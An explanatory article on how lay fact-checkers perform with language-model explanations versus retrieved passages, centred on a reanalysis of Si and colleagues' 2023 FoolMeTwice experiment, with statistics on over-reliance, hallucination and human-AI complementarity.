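# Whether Language Models Help People Verify Claims, and When Their Wrong Answers Mislead

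## Checking a claim with a model's help: the basic ideas

Fact-checking means establishing whether a claim is true. Organisations such as PolitiFact employ journalists to do it, and people do it informally when they look up something they have read. Many people now use a language model for part of this work. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Users paste in a claim, ask whether it is true, and get an answer with reasons within seconds.

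Whether a language model leaves people better informed depends on how often it is right and on what they do with its answers. People may ignore a correct answer or notice that an answer is wrong, so researchers test the person and the model together. In most of these experiments, the *checker*, the person who decides whether the claim is true, has no training in fact-checking.

### The steps of a check

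In a 2020 presidential debate, Donald Trump claimed that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) use this claim in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* to show how fact-checking works. A journalist has to find job figures for both periods, judge how reliable each source is, and compare the figures with what Trump said before reaching a verdict. The verdict here was "false", because manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the recession. This work can take a professional hours or days.

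Checking a claim takes four steps: finding evidence, judging its source, comparing the evidence with the claim, and deciding whether the claim is true. Professionals also choose which claims to check and write up the result, as Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) describe in *Show Me the Work*. People checking a claim for themselves already have the claim and don't need to write up the result.

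A search engine does the first step for the checker. It ranks pages by relevance to the query, but a highly relevant page can be wrong, so the checker still has to do the other three steps. Experiments often imitate this situation by showing people *retrieved passages*, source text that a search system selects, with no verdict on whether the claim is true.

A language model takes over the comparing and the deciding as well. It returns a *verdict*, its stated answer that the claim is true, false or undecided, and usually an *explanation*, the reasons it gives for the verdict. A model working alone relies on what it retained from training, and the checker may see no evidence. *Grounding* means giving the model retrieved passages to base its answer on. Current chatbots also decide whether to search and what to search for. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) gave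 four models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions whose answers had changed after the models were trained. The models searched the web for 88 to 94% of these questions.

The checker then has to decide whether to believe the model. They can still open the sources and check the claim by hand, but that uses up much of the time the model saved. One design is meant to keep the checker involved by giving a *contrastive explanation* instead of a single verdict. It shows two model-written arguments side by side, one that the claim is true and one that it is false.

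Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" to mean the supporting details that come with an answer. They don't assume that these details describe how the model reached the answer. A model can produce a sensible-looking argument for a verdict that it reached in some other way.

### How a fluent answer comes to be wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong answer is missing or poor evidence. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. But Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. In longer searches, one such error can undermine every later step. Liang,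 Liu and colleagues (*SearchAuditor*, 2026) examined 1,243 failed searches and describe how a model may trust an unverified source or overlook key evidence and still produce an answer that reads well.

Better access to evidence helps models check claims, but it doesn't prevent every error. Walters and colleagues tested models on 50 outdated claims about sport. The model gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page among search results, and none when the researchers gave it that page. The smaller qwen3-8b went from 16 wrong endorsements in 49 to 8, and in those 8 cases it gave the old answer even though the correct one was in its input.

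The second kind of error is misreading good evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ChatGPT. The claim, worded in deliberately florid language, was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then confirmed it by saying that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx.

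Which of these two errors is more common seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to find. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims, first with tiny collections of hand-picked evidence. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence did settle, though the model had been given the complete evidence for 33 of them. Sometimes the model abstained, and in 18 cases the system's automatic rules overturned a definite verdict. With full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Kale's tests on the open web fit this pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for answers that had recently changed, 44% of its failed searches came from a badly worded query, 40% from outdated or weak sources, and only 16% from failing to use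 the right information after finding it.

The third cause is invention, which researchers usually call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that says "I don't know" when unsure, just as a student does better on a multiple-choice exam by leaving no blanks. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a guess about them is nearly always wrong.

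Search stops models from making up some facts. In one example from *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model without search agreed that Steve Carell voiced a character and added, "This is a well-documented fact." With search results, it corrected the name to Johnny Depp. But models also make things up when sources are present. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins. The model cited Wikipedia as saying he was third, though Torre ranks fifth. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced mistakes in AI-Q, an Nvidia system in which several models search and write reports together, and classed 79% of those made by its "researcher" component as hallucinations.

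None of this necessarily shows in a model's tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate a model's answers during training often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to give them. Search may even make stated confidence less informative. Kale found that, on questions about older facts, web access raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 73 to 87% but also made it more overconfident. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 0.08 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

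### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that the model's verdict is either right or wrong, and that the checker either accepts or rejects it.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts the verdict | Correct decision | Over-reliance |
| Checker rejects the verdict | Under-reliance | Correct decision |

*Over-reliance* is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right, which can be just as harmful. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against using one to measure the other in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, since a person may rely on a system without much trusting it.

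*Conditional accuracy* is the checker's accuracy measured separately on claims the model got right (left column) and claims it got wrong (right column). If the only possible answers are "true" and "false", accuracy on the first group is the share of the model's correct verdicts that checkers accept, and accuracy on the second is the share of its wrong verdicts that they reject.

A made-up example shows why claims the model gets right and claims it gets wrong need separate counts. In this example, the model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and people without help judge 60% correctly in each group. With the model's help, they accept 90% of its right verdicts and reject 30% of its wrong ones. They now judge 78 claims correctly (72 plus 6), up from 60, but their accuracy on the 20 claims the model got wrong has halved, from 60% to 30%. A search engine that raised accuracy to 78% in both groups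 would give the same average without that loss. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) makes this point about published comparisons, in which people often do about equally well on average with a language model and with web search, but the average does not show the risk of relying on the model.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. The overall score improved, but this could be misleading because there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. People who simply agree with the model more often will also score higher on average if the model is right often enough.

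Claims that a model gets wrong may also be hard for people, so low accuracy in the right-hand column does not by itself prove that the model misled anyone. The fair comparison is with checkers who judged the same claims without seeing the model's verdict.

Definitions of over-reliance also vary between studies. The table counts a person as over-relying even if they would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It records the person's first answer and counts over-reliance only when they abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Rates on this measure tend to look low. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI partners, wrong AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, so under-reliance was the more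 common error in that setting.

Some experiments ask people how strongly they believe an item, such as a news headline, instead of asking for a decision. They then measure *discernment*, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. If people rate true headlines at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, discernment is 30. If a warning lowers both ratings by ten points, discernment is still 30, because people have become more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. When a model tries to persuade people, the corresponding question is whether it has a *truth advantage*, meaning it persuades better when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

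### Crowdworkers and random assignment

Most of the people who check claims in these studies are crowdworkers, who sign up on a website such as Prolific and complete short tasks for pay. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims each with an AI system's help. They paid £4.50 for about half an hour's work and excluded 22 people who failed more than one attention or memory check.

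Researchers use crowdworkers partly because professional fact-checkers are hard to recruit. In May 2024 there were only 439 independent fact-checking projects in the world. When Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein advertised through mailing lists, social media and an international conference for professionals to interview, they received more than 200 spurious replies and 31 genuine ones, and ended up with ten participants. Lay people are also the right group for studying what happens when ordinary readers consult a chatbot, but they are a poor guide to what trained fact-checkers would do. Yet 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. Paid participants checking claims that somebody else chose may also care less about the answer than a person with a real question.

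The 2026 experiment randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, one saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and one saw no real explanation. With enough people, random assignment should make the groups alike on average in knowledge, patience and opinion of AI, and in traits that nobody measured. If one group then does better by more than luck would produce, what it saw is the cause.

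The same logic does not apply to participants' existing traits or their own choices. In that experiment, people who reported more trust in the system also followed it more often. But trust was not randomly assigned, and the questionnaire came after the task, so trust may have led people to follow the system, or following it may have made them trust it more.

Researchers also decide how often the AI is wrong, which shapes any overall figure. Half of the eight predictions were incorrect. Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, for an overall rate of 55%. With fewer wrong predictions the overall rate would have been higher even if people had behaved identically in each column. (The alternative on offer was "do more research", so declining a prediction did not commit anyone to the opposite answer.)

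### An old problem with a new ingredient

People trusted machines too much long before chatbots. The field took several terms from research on "trust in automation": *complacency* and *automation bias* both mean deferring to an automated system without enough scrutiny, and *disuse* means neglecting a system that would have helped. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links the field's experimental set-up to studies of human advice, going back at least to 1997, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice.

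Researchers hoped that if an AI system explained its reasons, people would spot the bad ones. The results were already discouraging by the time ChatGPT became popular. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed experiments with earlier AI systems, whose explanations often just marked which features of the input had counted most. They found that the explanations had frequently failed to produce appropriate reliance on the systems and had sometimes made reliance less appropriate.

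By default, language models usually support their answers with detail in fluent prose, probably because people prefer longer responses and training follows that preference. Kim and colleagues suggest that readers who do not engage closely with an explanation may judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise, and experiments find that people often follow explanations that are wrong. Someone who knows the subject can check the details against memory, but people usually ask because they don't know it. They then have little to go on except the text itself, and a passage quoted from Wikipedia looks equally convincing whether or not it supports the verdict.

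## The 2023 experiment: model explanations against retrieved passages

Si and colleagues compared two ways of helping someone check a claim: giving them source text to read, or giving them ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim is true. Their experiment framed the question for much of the later research. They released it in October 2023 and published it in June 2024 at NAACL, a leading conference on language technology. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced.

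### Claims written to fool people

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of 12,968 statements about the contents of Wikipedia. In *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) describe collecting the statements through an online game that Google employees played. A player received a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false statement about it, and marked one or two pieces of text that showed whether the statement was true. Other players then saw two statements and tried to identify the false one before time ran out.

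A quick correct answer earned up to 120 points. Players lost points for waiting and for each piece of Wikipedia evidence they asked to see. If they answered correctly, the points they had lost went to the writers, but if they answered wrongly, neither side won any of these points. Writers therefore did best with claims that players could judge correctly, but only slowly and with evidence. Players picked the wrong statement 20.4% of the time.

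Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that had fooled both people and computer models. About a quarter required working out when something happened. One was that animal hunts in the Colosseum continued until the 10th century, but the last one Wikipedia mentions took place in 523. Another quarter required other reasoning, such as combining two facts or applying a definition. Most of the rest either had unusual wording that made the evidence hard to recognize, like the claim about Charles Evans Hughes, or contained words that led a search system to the wrong text.

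The game encouraged writers to make their claims hard to look up. It showed them which passages a simple search system would find and highlighted the words that had helped the system, so that they could choose different words. An ordinary rumour would probably be easier to look up.

Si and colleagues sampled 200 of these claims, half true and half false, each needing at least two Wikipedia sentences as evidence. A checker who guessed would be right half the time. The topics ranged from geography and science to music and sport. Each claim was a plain factual statement that was either true or false, so the experiment does not cover statements that mislead through selective framing.

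### Five groups and one set of evidence

The checkers were 80 lay people from Prolific, in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and briefly explained how they had decided. Si and colleagues paid at least $14 an hour, with bonuses for people who did particularly well. They report 1,500 judgements in total, although 80 people judging 20 claims each makes 1,600.

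For each claim, a search program picked the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 188 words each. One group of checkers judged the claims unaided. A second group saw the top paragraph and could click to open the other nine. The instructions discouraged everyone from searching the internet.

Si and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same ten paragraphs, asked whether the claim was true, and told it to "Explain in a short paragraph". A third group of checkers saw only the resulting explanation, which included ChatGPT's verdict. A fourth group saw a contrastive explanation, in which ChatGPT answered separate requests to explain why the claim was true and why it was false. The fifth group saw the ten paragraphs and the ordinary explanation, which in this case cited the paragraphs.

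ChatGPT and the checkers worked from the same paragraphs, so the comparison isolates what the model contributed by reading and judging them. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly with the paragraphs but only 59.5% without them, which is about how well people did unaided.

The search program found all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest. This implies that about 32 of its 44 wrong verdicts came when it had all the necessary evidence. Most of its errors in this experiment therefore came from reading or reasoning, and better search alone would not have removed them.

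### Similar accuracy in less than half the time

Unaided checkers judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those who read the passages reached 73%, and those who read ChatGPT's explanation reached 74%. Both groups clearly did better than the unaided checkers, and the one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. But checkers took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.01 minutes with the explanation.

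The explanation's apparent advantage in these figures depends on whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation gave the right verdict on the claim.

| What checkers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

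Three of the five groups never saw the ordinary explanation, so their rows show how people did on the same claims without it. The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, who scored 49% on them unaided and 61% on the rest. Checkers who read a wrong explanation did worse still, at 35%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

These figures mean that people accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and 87% of its right ones, so they did not follow it blindly. Some of this agreement would have happened without ChatGPT's help. The unaided group gave the same answer as ChatGPT for 61% of the claims it got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Compared with this group, reading the explanation raised agreement by 26 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and by 14 when it was wrong.

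People who read the passages instead scored 18 points higher than unaided checkers on the claims that ChatGPT got right, and still scored 5 points higher on those it got wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) later saw a similar pattern at Google DeepMind, which they describe in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Showing people only the evidence avoided the over-reliance that came with AI labels and explanations.

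### What a convincing wrong argument looks like

Two claims from the contrastive condition show why some bad arguments are easy to catch and others are not. One was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. This is true. ChatGPT's supporting argument named the spacecraft, Voyager 2, gave the date of its flyby as 25 August 1989, and put the number of known moons at 14. (Astronomers have since raised the count to 16, so the claim still holds.)

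The opposing argument used nearly the same facts. It also began with Voyager 2's 1989 flyby, but then mentioned discussions and proposals for future missions to Neptune and concluded that "more than one spacecraft has visited". It gave the number of moons as 14 and cited this as contradicting the claim that Neptune has more than 13.

Both steps are wrong, because a proposed mission has not visited anything and 14 is more than 13. A reader can see this without knowing any astronomy by comparing each sentence with the one before. Someone who skims might miss it because the paragraph is laid out like a sound argument. It opens with the statement that the claim is false, attributes its facts to Wikipedia, gives an exact date, and introduces its conclusion with "therefore".

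The top search result took more work to use. It described how the spacecraft flew past the moons Nereid and Triton and found a magnetic field tilted like that of Uranus. The portion that Si and colleagues reproduce does not include how many spacecraft have visited Neptune or how many moons it has. A checker with only the passages would have had to look further down the list and put the answer together, which helps explain the extra minute and a half.

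The claim about Joe Torre is harder. The claim is that Torre managed the New York Yankees, led them to four World Series titles, and ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. All of this is correct except the ranking, which should be fifth. Such errors are typical of FoolMeTwice, where a player could change one detail in a true sentence.

ChatGPT's supporting argument added that Torre managed the Yankees from 1996 to 2007 and repeated that he ranks third with 2,326 wins. Its refuting argument listed six pennants and four World Series titles, and gave his rank as fifth, with the same 2,326 wins. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, and neither contradicted itself.

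A checker who doesn't know baseball can't tell which of these two paragraphs is true by reading them more carefully. The false one is no vaguer than the true one, and its extra detail about the years is accurate. A list of managers ranked by wins would settle the question, as would the Wikipedia sentence that ChatGPT's output supposedly reported, but people in the contrastive group had neither. Si and colleagues report that some of them chose the wrong side.

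### Why people believed ChatGPT, and when they didn't

The comments people left after each claim suggest two main reasons for accepting a wrong explanation. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the retrieved passages. Quotations convinced people even when they were wrong or did not support the conclusion, and people in this group could not see the passages to check them. Others said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

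People also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. If they had noticed something odd and stopped to think, the wrong explanations should have taken longer.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, the explanation about Charles Evans Hughes labeled the claim false while confirming it. "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim," one person wrote. Checking for contradictions requires no outside knowledge, but it works only when the model makes a visible mistake, so it would have caught the bad argument about Neptune but missed the one about Torre.

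People also rejected correct explanations. In 46.4% of these cases they relied on their own knowledge or a guess, and in 25.0% they objected to wrong or weak reasoning in the explanation. One claim was that Alcatraz had a music room where prisoners could earn playing time through good behaviour. ChatGPT correctly labelled it false, but one checker disagreed because they thought they remembered from a tour of the prison that it was true. Scepticism towards the model helps only if the checker has better evidence.

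People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Si and colleagues converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People without any help were unsure throughout, as they should have been. Among those who had help, average confidence was above 0.6 for both correct and wrong judgements. People who read only ChatGPT's explanations were less confident than people who read passages, whether they were right or wrong, so the explanations were not especially responsible for the misplaced confidence. Reading several paragraphs of Wikipedia seems to have made people feel well informed even when they had drawn the wrong conclusion.

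### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried two remedies for over-reliance. One of them, the contrastive explanation, left out the verdict so that people could not simply adopt it. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that the ordinary explanation had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims that it had got right.

Both changes occur because the checker has to choose between two opposing arguments. A checker who sees a single explanation and defers to ChatGPT is right whenever ChatGPT is right, but one who sees both arguments sometimes finds the weaker one more convincing. ChatGPT was right on most claims, so the losses outweighed the gains. Weighting the two figures by the share of claims in each category gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, below the 74% for the ordinary explanation and the 73% for the passages.

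In 41.8% of the comments in this group, people described weighing one argument against the other. "The refutation seems more logically sound," one wrote. Another thought the supporting side was "trying too hard to make the claim true". These people were judging how well ChatGPT argued, which is sensible in a debate but has little to do with whether a claim like the one about Torre is true.

In another 26.9% of the comments, people said that both sides had reached the same answer. One false claim referred to "the only verified original sled prop" from the film *Citizen Kane*. ChatGPT's supporting argument called the claim true but mentioned that there was more than one such sled, and a checker saw that this refuted the claim. In several other cases, ChatGPT was asked to argue that a claim was false but responded that it was true. People reasonably took this as a sign that there was no good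 argument against the claim.

So contrastive explanations helped partly because GPT-3.5 could not argue well for both sides. A model that could would not give checkers this clue. Still, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that arguments for and against an AI answer best helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on science and maths exam problems. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also recommends exploring such explanations further.

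### The explanation together with its sources

The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. Ideally, people would read the explanation quickly and turn to the passages when something seemed doubtful. This would be faster than reading the passages alone and more reliable than using only the explanation.

People who saw both the explanation and the passages lost the speed advantage of the explanation alone. They took 2.7 minutes a claim, slightly longer than people who saw only the passages. Like people who saw only the explanation, they had high accuracy (87%) on claims that ChatGPT got right. On claims that it got wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation and 54% for people who saw only the passages, so seeing the evidence did not fully undo the effect of a wrong verdict.

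This is a little surprising, because most people in this group said they had decided by reading the passages. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their comments pointed to information in the passages, and only 15.9% to a contradiction in ChatGPT's text. Warren and colleagues also later found that people rated the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information. People may not notice how much a verdict affects how they read the evidence, though Si and colleagues did not test this directly.

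People also make errors when they read the sources. When people in this group rejected a correct explanation, they had misread the evidence in 38.1% of cases and lacked sufficient evidence in 28.6%. One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT listed nine tours from the passages and said they did not support the figure of eleven. One checker wrote, "I didn't find anything about 11 tours, just a couple of them," and then judged the claim true.

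### How firm the results are

Si and colleagues gave the passages group a fixed list of ten paragraphs, which they call a search engine. Participants could not type a query, try different words or open another site. This probably lowered the passages group's accuracy, which fell sharply on claims for which the list lacked some of the evidence. A person using Google would search again. On the other hand, every paragraph came from Wikipedia, so participants did not have to tell reliable sources from bad ones. The experiment compares reading an explanation with reading its source material, and is weaker evidence about how ChatGPT compares with web search.

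People also probably did not read all of the source material. Ten paragraphs of 188 words come to nearly 1,900 words, which would take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. People in the passages group spent two and a half minutes, including the time to decide. Their 73% accuracy therefore reflects skimming, helped by highlighted keywords. Those who read an explanation were limited too, because they could not ask ChatGPT a follow-up question.

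The experiment also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so it can't show what made the wrong answers convincing, as the paper's title describes them. People who read a wrong explanation may have been persuaded by its reasoning, or they may simply have deferred to the word "false" at the start. The comments about convincing quotations suggest that the reasoning played some part. So does later work by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

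The labels in FoolMeTwice are not perfect either. Of the 50 difficult claims that Eisenschlos and colleagues examined, two had the wrong label and two lacked a necessary piece of evidence. Other labels are debatable. The dataset labels as true a claim that the composer Darius Milhaud had a child who was his second cousin, because Milhaud married his cousin. In standard usage, a cousin's child is a first cousin once removed. Mislabelled claims would tend to be overrepresented among those ChatGPT supposedly got wrong, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled claim counts as an error. People who accepted that verdict would count as misled even though they were right. A few such claims could not explain a figure as low as 35%, but they may have lowered it somewhat.

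The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had few people and few wrong explanations. Each person in the explanation group saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, so the group's 35% is based on about 70 judgements, drawn from 44 claims. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. Luck alone would produce about that much variation over so few claims, so the scores can't show whether some people were better than others at spotting errors.

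The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals for each difference, in percentage points, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Si and colleagues report. If a range includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Comparison | Claims | Difference in accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation against passages | All | +1 | −7 to +9 |
| Explanation against claim only | Explanation wrong | −14 | −31 to +3 |
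| Explanation against passages | Explanation wrong | −19 | −36 to −2 |
| Contrastive against ordinary explanation | Explanation wrong | +21 | +4 to +38 |
| Contrastive explanation against passages | Explanation wrong | +2 | −16 to +20 |
| Both together against explanation | Explanation wrong | +8 | −6 to +22 |
| Both together against passages | Explanation wrong | −11 | −27 to +5 |
| Both together against passages | Explanation right | +8 | −2 to +18 |

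The finding that people did worse with a wrong explanation than with passages holds up, though the true gap could be anywhere from very small to very large. The more striking finding, that people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help, is less certain. Si and colleagues call that drop significant but report no test for it, and the calculation puts it on the borderline of significance. A real drop is the most likely reading of the data, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

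The paper's other tests are also more lenient than they first appear. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The paper's p-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so give half the usual value. Si and colleagues say they corrected for running several tests, which makes a fluke more likely, but the printed values do not seem to include a correction. The benefit of contrastive explanations on claims that ChatGPT got wrong has a p-value of 0.009. Adjusting for all nine of the paper's hypotheses would raise it to about 0.08, but adjusting only for the two about contrastive explanations would leave it below 0.05.

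Si and colleagues write in their introduction that both remedies significantly reduced over-reliance, but their detailed results give a p-value of 0.15 for passages combined with an explanation, which is not significant. They also conclude that the combination offers no complementary benefit and might be redundant. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion, because with groups of 16 it would miss a real difference of 15 points on the wrong explanations more than half the time.

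The combination may have been the most accurate of the five conditions. Weighting its two scores by the share of claims in each category gives about 77% overall, against 73% for the passages alone. A four-point gap could easily be due to chance, and a study would need about 140 people in each group to be likely to detect it.

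## What follows if the model is right more often

ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims in the 2023 experiment correctly, and language models have improved a great deal since then. A short formula estimates how often people would judge claims correctly with a more accurate model, assuming they still responded to right and wrong answers as they did in 2023. Later research gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

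### The formula and its break-even points

A checker's overall accuracy, A, is a weighted average of the two conditional accuracies:

A = p·c + (1 − p)·w

Here p is the share of claims the model judges correctly, c is the checker's accuracy on those claims, and w is the checker's accuracy on the rest. For people who read ChatGPT's explanations, Si and colleagues measured c as 0.87 and w as 0.35. With p at 0.78, the formula gives 0.78 × 0.87 + 0.22 × 0.35, or about 76%. The observed accuracy was 74%. The two figures probably differ because each person saw only 20 of the 200 claims, so the share of correct explanations people saw was not exactly 78%.

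| What checkers see | Observed, p = 0.78 | Calculated, p = 0.78 | Calculated, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 58% | 60% |
| Retrieved passages | 73% | 74% | 78% |
| Explanation | 74% | 76% | 84% |

People checked claims 8 percentage points more accurately with ChatGPT's explanations than with passages when ChatGPT was right, but 19 points less accurately when it was wrong. If p is the share of claims ChatGPT gets right, these effects cancel out when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), or at about p = 0.70. Compared with no help, explanations raised accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so they improve accuracy overall once p exceeds about 0.35. ChatGPT was right on only slightly more than 70% of the claims, which is why people were about equally accurate with explanations and with passages.

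The break-even point against passages is very uncertain. The 19-point loss could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 36 points, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 0.20 to 0.82 even if the gain were exactly 8 points. The gain could also be zero, in which case explanations would never overtake passages.

In the passages row, calculated accuracy rises from 74% to 78%, even though people in that group never saw ChatGPT's verdict and a better model could not have changed their answers. It rises because the formula treats every claim that a better model gets right as if it were as easy for people as the claims ChatGPT got right. That would make sense if the model did better because people asked it about easier claims. If a better model judged the same 200 claims, the passages group would stay at about 74% and the unaided group at 58%. The break-even points would then rise to about 0.74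 and 0.45.

### Counting the errors

Reading explanations is faster than reading passages, which changes the comparison. At 1.01 minutes a claim, a person reading explanations would check about 59 claims an hour and, at the observed accuracy of 74%, judge 44 correctly and 15 incorrectly. A person reading passages would check about 24, judging 17 correctly and 6 incorrectly. Someone with a long list of claims might accept nine more mistakes an hour in return for 27 more correct answers. For a single claim, reading the explanation saves a minute and a half, with about the same risk of being wrong.

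The next table applies the 2023 values of c and w to 1,000 claims. All of its figures are calculated.

| Per 1,000 claims, with explanations | p = 0.78 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts that checkers accept | 143 | 32 |
| Right verdicts that checkers reject | 101 | 124 |
| Checkers' wrong judgements in total | 244 | 156 |
| The model's own wrong verdicts | 220 | 50 |

The more accurate model cuts the number of errors that checkers accept by more than three quarters. But checkers also reject more right verdicts, because it gives more of them. At p = 0.95, about four in five of the checkers' mistakes would come from under-reliance, meaning they rejected a verdict that was right.

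These totals count all mistakes equally, although believing a false claim about a medicine can do more harm than doubting a true one about baseball. At p = 0.78, explanations would lose their lead over passages if mistakes on claims the model gets wrong did about one and a half times as much harm as other mistakes. At p = 0.95, those mistakes would have to do eight times as much harm.

### When a person improves on the model

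ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, more often than the people who read its explanations. They rejected 35% of its wrong verdicts and 13% of its right ones, so for every 1,000 claims they corrected about 77 wrong verdicts and threw out about 101 right ones. They rejected wrong verdicts at 2.7 times the rate of right ones, but because ChatGPT gave about 3.5 right verdicts for every wrong one, they needed at least 3.5 times the rate to match its accuracy. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would need 19 times the rate.

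A person and an AI system show *complementary performance* when they do better together than either would alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out that in earlier studies, explanations had improved the team's performance only where the AI alone beat both the person and the team. In those cases, people could have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

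Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find the same pattern across a wide range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the second comparison, the combination did 0.46 better where people outperformed the AI and 0.54 worse where the AI outperformed people.

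*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the studies from 2022 and 2023, people with AI did neither better nor worse overall than the better of people alone or AI alone, which gave some reason to hope that newer systems would improve on this. But when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers, they found a loss of 0.35 on the same comparison, or 0.20 without outlying experiments. People with AI still beat people alone, by 0.53.

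AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Only 54 experiments measured the AI on its own, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The 2023 fact-checking experiment does fit it well, though.

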